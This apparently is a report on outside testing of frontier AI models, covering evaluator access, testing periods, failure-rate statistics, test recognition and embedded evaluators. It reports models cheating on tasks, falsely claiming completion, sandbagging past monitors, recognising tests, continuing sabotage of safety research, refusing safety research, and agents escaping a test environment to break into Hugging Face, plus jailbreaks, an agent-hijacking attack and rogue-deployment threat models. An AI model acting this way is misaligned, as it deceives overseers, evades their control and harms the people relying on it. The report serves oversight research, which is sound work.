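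Deeper access made a larger difference in an auditing game where teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not. The result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the three resources separately. They trained probes to carry out three auditing tasks, and varied how much of a model each probe had access to, how many queries it could use and the probe's size. They scored the two detection tasks on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

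In one task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, because the substituted answers looked just as plausible as honest ones. Access to the raw output score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

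In another task, probes had to recognise lies told by four large language models. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, averaged 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and reached 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. A developer that refused internal access could therefore make up for much of the loss in score by allowing more queries.

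These detectors performed much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the others. For one kind of lie, probes with more internal access did worse than those with less, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the training examples. An evaluator cannot know in advance which kinds of lies a new model will tell, so a high score on familiar ones offers limited reassurance.

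The remaining task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to calculate reliable averages.

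Charnock and colleagues think that one aspect of access generally cannot replace another, and give the example of backdoors, which are very hard to find from outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues show that whether one can replace another depends on the task. But their figures will not transfer directly to a new commercial model, because two of the three tasks used small artificial classifiers and the researchers had correct answers with which to train their probes. Better methods might also achieve more with the same access.

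The fairness result matters for Harrington and Vermeulen's claim about developers' priorities. If researchers who study bias can do much of their work with many queries and no access to internals, a developer cannot easily turn them away by citing the security of those internals. Concern about leaking trade secrets better explains limits on tests of deception, which both OpenAI and outside safety researchers already treat as a priority, than limits on bias research.

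### What evaluators received for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside evaluators different kinds of access. METR could read the model's reasoning in some of its assessments and received all the key background information it requested. Apollo could also read the reasoning, but OpenAI limited how quickly it could send requests. SecureBio tested both the safeguarded and helpful-only versions through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model.

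OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' chains of thought. OpenAI said this helped the institute find weaknesses more easily than a malicious user could. FAR.AI, another outside evaluator, spent 80 hours over a week attacking the model through the API. It found a possible way past the monitoring system, but using it made the model's answers much worse. UK AISI's better result may be partly due to its information about the safeguards, but it also worked with OpenAI for longer and had different staff.

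OpenAI also recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to test whether GPT-5 helped with planning violent attacks. They compared anonymous answers from GPT-5 and an earlier model side by side, and judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. OpenAI describes no helpful-only version for this campaign, although violent attacks are a serious risk. The testers could compare the products' safety without one, but they could learn little from two safeguarded models about how much help GPT-5 could give if its safeguards failed.

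Some evidence suggests that the depth of access follows a developer's priorities. OpenAI has said that organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety, which are both among its tracked categories, tried models with and without safeguards. It also gave Apollo deep access to test for scheming, a subject outside those categories that OpenAI had singled out for research.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released the following year, METR (2026) lists the access it received:

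- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, through an API
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for outside assessors
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk

METR does not mention output probabilities, fine-tuning or activations. On the scale Charnock and colleagues use, METR's access was black-box with some additional information. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI evaluated the same model's alignment and how well people can monitor it, and that Apollo evaluated it for sandbagging.

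Even with this access, METR could not reliably measure the model's ability. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. The main problem was the test, and seeing the model's internals would not have fixed it.

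METR also could not tell whether a future model was becoming safer or only better at hiding its misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to check whether the model had learned to evade the monitors. Testing a finished model through an API does not give evaluators that access, which is one argument for placing them inside companies.

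Getting more information can help an evaluator reach a better-supported conclusion but leave it less free to publish that conclusion. OpenAI had the right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public material. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, and that it is reasonable for developers to check for sensitive details. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

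### Sharing a model without handing it over

Developers have reason to fear leaks at every level of access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even an ordinary API lets people extract training data, infer some of a model's characteristics or train a rival model on its answers. With activations and gradients (the signals that guide changes to a model during training), an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. That would hurt a company whose main asset is its model far more than a leaked test result would.

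A controlled interface, which keeps the model on the developer's servers, can reduce this risk. The evaluator requests specific operations, such as fine-tuning the model on a set of examples or returning its activations for a prompt. Bucknall and Trager proposed research APIs that would work this way. They also wanted developers to tell researchers exactly which model the API was running and to keep that model available after newer ones replaced it. Otherwise, an evaluator could not be sure that a surprising result came from the model it meant to test, and might not be able to repeat the experiment later.

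The interface does not remove the risk, because the data it returns can reveal secrets. It also limits evaluators to the operations the developer chose to build, which may exclude an unusual experiment that would have found a problem. The developer may also be able to read evaluators' prompts. OpenAI has offered some evaluators zero data retention, which means it does not keep their requests. This lowers the risk that confidential test questions will end up in a later model's training data.

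Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that can process confidential data without revealing it to the other people involved. The evaluator could run the test there, and the enclave would release only the agreed result. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove a claim about its training data without showing the data. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them widely. Existing enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Even a perfect enclave would hide the details that help an evaluator notice something it had not planned to look for.

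Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. An evaluator could then draw on far more documents, but would have to trust the model not to leave out the important parts. The evaluator might also be relying on a model made by the company it is assessing.

On-site work avoids many of these technical problems, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only a few members of the team. But working on site does not guarantee deep access. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

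## How long testers have and whether findings change the launch

METR spent about three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its launch, while UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. The length of a test affects what outsiders can find, and the timing of their report affects what the developer can still change.

### Documented access periods

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, has the most useful list of access periods. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the original documents are better evidence where available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 give some periods directly, and SecureBio gave dates for its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

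The weekday counts in the table come from the calendar and include public holidays, so they are the most working days a tester could have had.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Calendar period | Weekdays in it | Working time stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3–9 September (7 days) | 5 | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Not stated | miclchen |
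| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Unknown | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, according to OpenAI | 10 or 11 | Three weeks, according to METR | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July–1 August (23 days) | 17 | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22–28 September (7 days) | 5 | Less than a week | miclchen |
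| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4–14 November (11 days) | 9 | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | 5 | At least 2–3 days of red teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Unknown | 3 working days | Anthropic |
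| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January–4 February at most (12 days) | 8 | Not stated | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April (8 days) | 6 | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October–13 November (19 days) | 15 | Not stated | SecureBio |

Testers often work for only part of the time they have access. US CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it red teaming. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, and miclchen reports that Apollo's testing took less time than the dates suggest. The two figures for o3 may both be right if METR's three weeks included analysis after its access ended.

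The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, describes the same period as often necessary for a substantially new system. Only GPT-5's testing came close, with 20 weekdays between METR's first checkpoint and the launch, although METR delivered preliminary results on the seventeenth.

Testing periods have not grown steadily. METR had o1-preview for a week in 2024 and GPT-5 for more than three weeks in 2025, but some of the shortest tests in the table date from late 2025 and early 2026. Large red-teaming campaigns can last longer. The one for GPT-4o began about ten weeks before the model's launch and continued for more than a month after it.

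The table also leaves out most outside testing, because miclchen included only models with a published duration. METR did not state how long it had GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's alignment findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 do not include the length of access, and neither does OpenAI's description of SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations done in partnership with developers, the latest of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It gives dates for the reports but not for the access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether testers generally had more time in late 2026 than a year earlier.

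Readers also cannot assume that the undisclosed periods were short. A developer might omit the duration because it was embarrassing or because nobody thought to include it. Including the start and end dates of access in each system card would show how long testers had without revealing anything sensitive.

### What a short period costs

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. They rely on basic prompting and public benchmarks, which tend to expose only obvious weaknesses. Short tests let developers use fewer staff for supervision and keep to a launch date.

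Long tasks make the shortage of time worse, because testers can run fewer of them. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI reports that the model completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester with time for only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes, and might have concluded that the attack was beyond the model. UK AISI also limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and found that performance was still improving at that limit.

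Testers may also need to fix a test after it has started. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. When it discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks, and its 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not blame a lack of time, but a short evaluation leaves no time to replace tasks that a model can cheat on.

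For tests that evaluators can repeat many times, a simple rule shows what extra days are worth. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The approximation is good for many trials, but for ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

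At 100 trials a day, the rule gives these results:

| Days of testing | Trials | Upper bound after no failures | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 6 | 600 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 15 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 22% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 14% |

Three days of testing without a failure would be consistent with up to 10,000 failures per million uses, and twenty days with up to 1,500. Neither bound is very reassuring for a failure that could kill people. The number of trials per day is an assumption. An evaluator with automated tests and high request limits could run thousands of short trials in an afternoon, while one running 20-hour cyberattacks might manage a handful a day.

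UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 show how rare the relevant failures can be. The institute started the model partway through a task in which it was already undermining AI safety research, and checked whether it would continue. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 samples, or about 0.13%. At that rate, a tester with 300 samples would have had a two-thirds chance of seeing no failures. With two failures in 1,482 samples, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.43%, compared with about 0.2% if there had been none.

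The calculation fails when trials are not independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Repeating a scenario helps if the model's behaviour varies between runs, but testers usually learn more from new scenarios, which take time to write.

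Attacks on safeguards violate the assumption more severely, because attackers learn from their failures. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A tester who stopped after five hours might have recorded hundreds of refusals and calculated a low failure rate.

Even with independent trials, the bound on the failure rate applies only to situations like those tested. If a model answers two thousand questions in English without a failure, that result puts no bound on its failure rate in Zulu.

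### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo looked for signs of misalignment, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious cases, but the model often remarked that it was being tested.

Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. In a summary Apollo co-wrote, Anthropic tells readers not to treat the testing as evidence that the model is aligned or misaligned. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, ten days after Apollo received the later checkpoint.

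More days with the same tests would not have helped much, because the model would have kept recognising them. Apollo needed time to build tests that the model would mistake for real work. If it had published its clean preliminary results with a caveat, many readers would have remembered only that an outside group had found nothing wrong. Declining made that misreading much harder. Anthropic also deserves some credit for printing the explanation in its own system card when it could have left Apollo out.

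UK AISI did report findings on the same model, Opus 4.6, after its three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research in its tasks. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The institute warned that it had tried only a few scenarios, that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident it would go unnoticed, and that the model's recognition of the tests might have affected the results.

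Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, while Apollo often saw the model recognise that it was being tested. The two organisations used different tests and may have had different checkpoints, so the results do not contradict each other. But the choice of outside tester affected whether Anthropic could report an outside alignment result at launch.

### When the tested model differs from the released one

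ARC never received the version of GPT-4 that the public got. Later testers also evaluated versions that differed from the released model, though the problem was milder. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the public version and report any differences.

A later checkpoint of a model can be better than an earlier one in some areas and worse in others. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. In its own assessment, it used the highest score from any checkpoint in each area. This is a cautious way to measure dangerous abilities, but an outside tester with only one checkpoint cannot use it.

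Combining results from different snapshots is harder for tests of behaviour. A model that deceived users in January and stopped after further training in February may be safer, or it may have learned to deceive only when nobody is checking. Averaging the two results would make little sense, so an outside tester would need to examine the final version and know something about the training in between.

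Longer tests can make the mismatch worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. A tester who starts early has time for careful work, but on a version the developer then changes, while one who waits for the final version may have only a few days with it.

Testing in two stages would ease the conflict. Evaluators could build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then rerun them on the release candidate. UK AISI did something close to this with Opus 4.6. It did its main testing on a snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. A rerun takes much less time than the original work, unless the results change and evaluators have to find out why.

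Safeguards can change between testing and release even if the model stays the same. After UK AISI found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards and supplied a new version for testing, but a configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. This is useful evidence, but it does not replace having the team that succeeded repeat its attack.

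### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running 2,000 trials instead of 300 may not reveal the problem. Evaluators can look for this behaviour in several ways, but each detects only part of it.

Testers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of this in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate Apollo had observed to that point.

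Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on a test, to see whether it would hide its abilities. The model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, but in 52% of those samples it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test, and it sometimes identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. Without the incentive, it showed such signs in 0% of samples. The high score may therefore be weaker evidence of honesty, and OpenAI reports it with a warning about how to interpret it.

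Recognizing a test did not prevent every bad result. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The doubt is mostly about clean results. A failure is still informative, because recognizing a test is unlikely to make a model behave worse.

Testers can also ask the model directly. UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations, one from real use and one from an evaluation, and it identified the evaluation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted much less often than Opus 4.5 did. So models can get better at telling tests from real use even as they mention the possibility of a test less often.

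By July 2026, UK AISI was using new methods to make its test settings more realistic. It credited them with reducing how often Claude Opus 5 mentioned a possible test, to 9.8% of samples in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. But when asked to distinguish the first evaluation from real use, the model was right 95% of the time. Anthropic also published the institute's warning that models may recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it.

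Evidence from a model's internal activity supports that warning. Anthropic gave an early snapshot of Opus 5 an expense-auditing task that did not mention grading, and the model's written reasoning did not mention it either. But when researchers used a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions, the output included reasoning about what a grader might want. The translations may be imperfect, and a tester who can only send prompts cannot compare the model's written reasoning with its internal activity.

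OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on evaluations on purpose and found that it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score from such a model therefore has less reason to trust a monitor that finds nothing suspicious. The result shows only what the model can do on request, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

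Realistic tests are the most direct remedy, but they take a long time to build. A convincing fake office needs plausible files, colleagues with consistent histories, and some tasks that offer no chance to misbehave. Evaluators who have three days must use settings they built for earlier models, which newer models may be better at recognizing as tests.

### Findings that led to fixes

The best-documented effect of outside testing is that developers fix their safeguards. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again.

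According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. One group of flaws let harmful content pass into or out of the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI says the institute believed that, by the end, attackers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and would trigger so many warnings while developing them that OpenAI would probably ban their accounts first.

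The arrangement was not tied to a single launch, so it avoided much of the time pressure shown in the table of access periods. A flaw that the institute found too late for ChatGPT Agent could still be fixed before GPT-5. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can achieve more than one-off pre-release tests.

US CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, shows how long some discoveries take. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but it attacked the released version later. It found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent.

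The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but customers were already using the product, so the finding could not have affected the launch. The institute had at first judged the vulnerabilities harmless, and it would have missed the attack if it had stopped testing then.

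OpenAI revised its retraining experiment for gpt-oss on the advice of outside reviewers, which improved the evidence for a release decision. Good evidence matters more for a downloadable model, because OpenAI cannot withdraw or repair every copy if a serious problem appears later. But in its account, OpenAI describes no change to the model or the launch as a result of the review.

UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led to several updates to the model's cyber safeguards, but OpenAI launched it without the institute's confirmation that the updates worked. By contrast, OpenAI fixed the weakness described in SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra before launching that model.

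Developers wrote or approved almost all these accounts. They choose which fixes to describe and have good reason to prefer stories in which an outsider found a flaw and engineers promptly removed it. The GPT-5.5 account is more credible because it is less flattering. OpenAI could have mentioned the updates and left out the failed attempt to verify them.

### Findings that questioned the launch

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before the model's launch in May 2025 and reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo advised against releasing that version, either inside the company or to the public.

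Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4. The launch did not go directly against the advice, but the advice did not stop the model from reaching the public. Apollo's published finding covers only the early snapshot, so readers depend on Anthropic's own tests to judge how far later training solved the problem. A second outside test, even a short one, would have been especially valuable.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and new monitoring of the model whenever it uses tools.

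Outsiders contributed to that rating through OpenAI's expert-led tests, which included work by Irregular, but OpenAI also used benchmarks and its own attempts to break into well-protected browsers and operating systems. Soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had decided that the model might reach Critical. The safety overview does not give an outside finding as the reason for the staged release, which delayed access for most paying customers by only a few days.

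A developer can also launch on time but restrict particular abilities. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI limited help with large-scale automated searches for software flaws, and with combining several flaws into one attack, to people in a programme for vetted security professionals. Advisers on its Cyber Frontier Risk Council helped judge what to restrict. They wanted much authorised security research to remain open to everyone, and identified other work that might be too sensitive for general release. OpenAI said it was using their advice to refine the restrictions, so the advice may loosen some and tighten others.

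These examples do not show how often outside findings delay a launch. Developers rarely announce a date far in advance, so a company could postpone a model for two weeks after a bad report without anyone outside knowing. A delay may also be unnecessary if engineers can fix the problem before the launch, for example if a classifier takes two days to fix and the launch is eleven days away.

The pattern may also reflect the kind of problem that outsiders report. A jailbreak can be demonstrated and the next step is obvious, and a developer can usually fix it without delaying the launch. Apollo's finding on Opus 4 concerned the model's general behaviour, which no filter could simply remove. For Opus 4.6, Apollo reported that nobody could yet interpret the results. Acting fully on that report would have meant waiting while Apollo built better tests, which might not have worked.

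If a developer confidentially told outside testers the planned launch date when they began, the testers would know about any delay. They could later report whether the date had moved after they delivered their findings, and the developer could explain why. This record would be most informative for models that launched on schedule despite a serious objection.

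## Outside evaluators working inside the company

A developer's staff may let a model write code, run experiments and operate company computers long before customers can try it, and delaying the launch does not prevent this. Some evaluators therefore argue that outside testing just before launch comes too late. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work inside their companies.

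### Why testing before launch can be too late

In January 2025, METR argued that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for the same view.

Some of the worst dangers may arise while only the company is using the model. A misaligned model might start a "rogue deployment", running on the company's computers outside the company's control, or try to corrupt its successor. Apollo notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught the break-in.

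Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who sends prompts through an API cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after it had caught them breaking their confinement. If that is right, even a perfect evaluation of the model would have missed the monitoring failure.

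Apollo's remaining reason for inside access is that models recognise tests. An evaluator inside the company can read records of the ordinary work a model does for employees, outside any test. The evaluator can also follow a model through training. In earlier joint research, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for. Someone who tested only the finished model might notice this tendency but could not tell when it began.

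Testing before launch is still useful for questions that are mostly about the product, such as whether a stranger can talk a chatbot into helping with a pathogen. SecureBio answered that question for GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks. But a launch date is a poor deadline for questions about what happens inside the company, and a deadline tied to internal use would suit them better. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 2026) carried a notice of a related story, that Anthropic had created a 14-day interval before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. Outsiders could do useful work in that interval if Anthropic gave them access, though METR had 23 days with GPT-5 and still relied on OpenAI's word for some of its assumptions.

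### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies in February and March 2026. It assessed the AI systems they were using internally, so its timing did not depend on any single launch.

In *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours says the main question is whether AI systems could already start rogue deployments inside AI companies, and divides the answer into motive, opportunity and means. A model might have a motive to seize more computing power, for example. It has more opportunity if staff let agents act without approving each step, or if it can use jailbreaks. On means, 80,000 Hours calls the models "brilliant idiots", very able at some things and foolish at others.

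As part of the work, a red teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. METR has tested internal monitoring systems this way at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities each time.

An assessment like this has some advantages for a developer. It doesn't threaten a launch date, and a company that takes part alongside three others is less likely to be singled out for a bad result. But a finding is easier for the developer to put aside when no decision is pending. METR also had to depend on what the four companies were willing to show it, which is the problem that "employee-like access" is supposed to solve.

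### The pledges and the open letter

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea". NPR and Mowshowitz treat his statement as a promise that OpenAI would provide such access.

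Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which cites statements by Altman and by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several employees of evaluation organisations. Besides independence and the use of several evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for:

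- **Access** equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and frank one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. Customers' data can stay off limits.
- **Publication** of methods, findings, evidence and terms. The company may redact material only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit.
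- **A direct line to the board** and other oversight bodies, without the company filtering what evaluators tell them.
- **Protection from retaliation**, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if the findings are unflattering.

"Employee-like" access could mean only the access a new recruit has. The signatories closed most of that loophole by specifying the access of senior staff who do comparable work. They did not say who would decide which staff are comparable, or what should happen if a company's own risk team lacks access to something important.

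### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools and systems is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This level of access is close to the standard in the open letter.

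Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a report for the French technology site Clubic, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This differs from the terms of a METR review that began before the announcement, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers still have to rely partly on Anthropic's conduct when judging that review's independence, because the contract did not protect it.

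The first large results under the new terms came on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. Earlier, when METR tested Claude Mythos 5 from outside the company, its findings supported Anthropic's view that the model was well short of replacing Anthropic's engineers. The two judgements answer different questions and may concern different models, so they don't prove that deeper access changed METR's mind.

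METR writes in the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might speed up other companies' work. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It did so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

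Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. The report covers how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, and a detailed account of what works could help every competitor go faster, which is part of what METR worries about. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and they came shortly before its IPO. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much each motive mattered.

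The secrecy is costly here because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it. With the evidence in public, other experts could have argued for a different reading. As things stand they can accept METR's judgement or Anthropic's. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point in remarks that EconoTimes took from TechCrunch: the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.)

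The right to publish without a veto matters less than the French and Japanese headlines suggest. If a company can remove the evidence, its evaluator can still state a conclusion but is less able to persuade anyone who doubts it. The power to remove evidence is still much weaker than a veto, because METR can tell readers that something is missing and how much depended on it.

Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. A consulting firm such as Accenture is more likely than a research nonprofit to do, or want to do, other business with an AI developer. The open letter would exclude an evaluator that did significant other business with the company. Readers would need to know how much other business, if any, Accenture does with Anthropic before they gave Accenture's findings the same weight as METR's.

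### Four pilots at OpenAI

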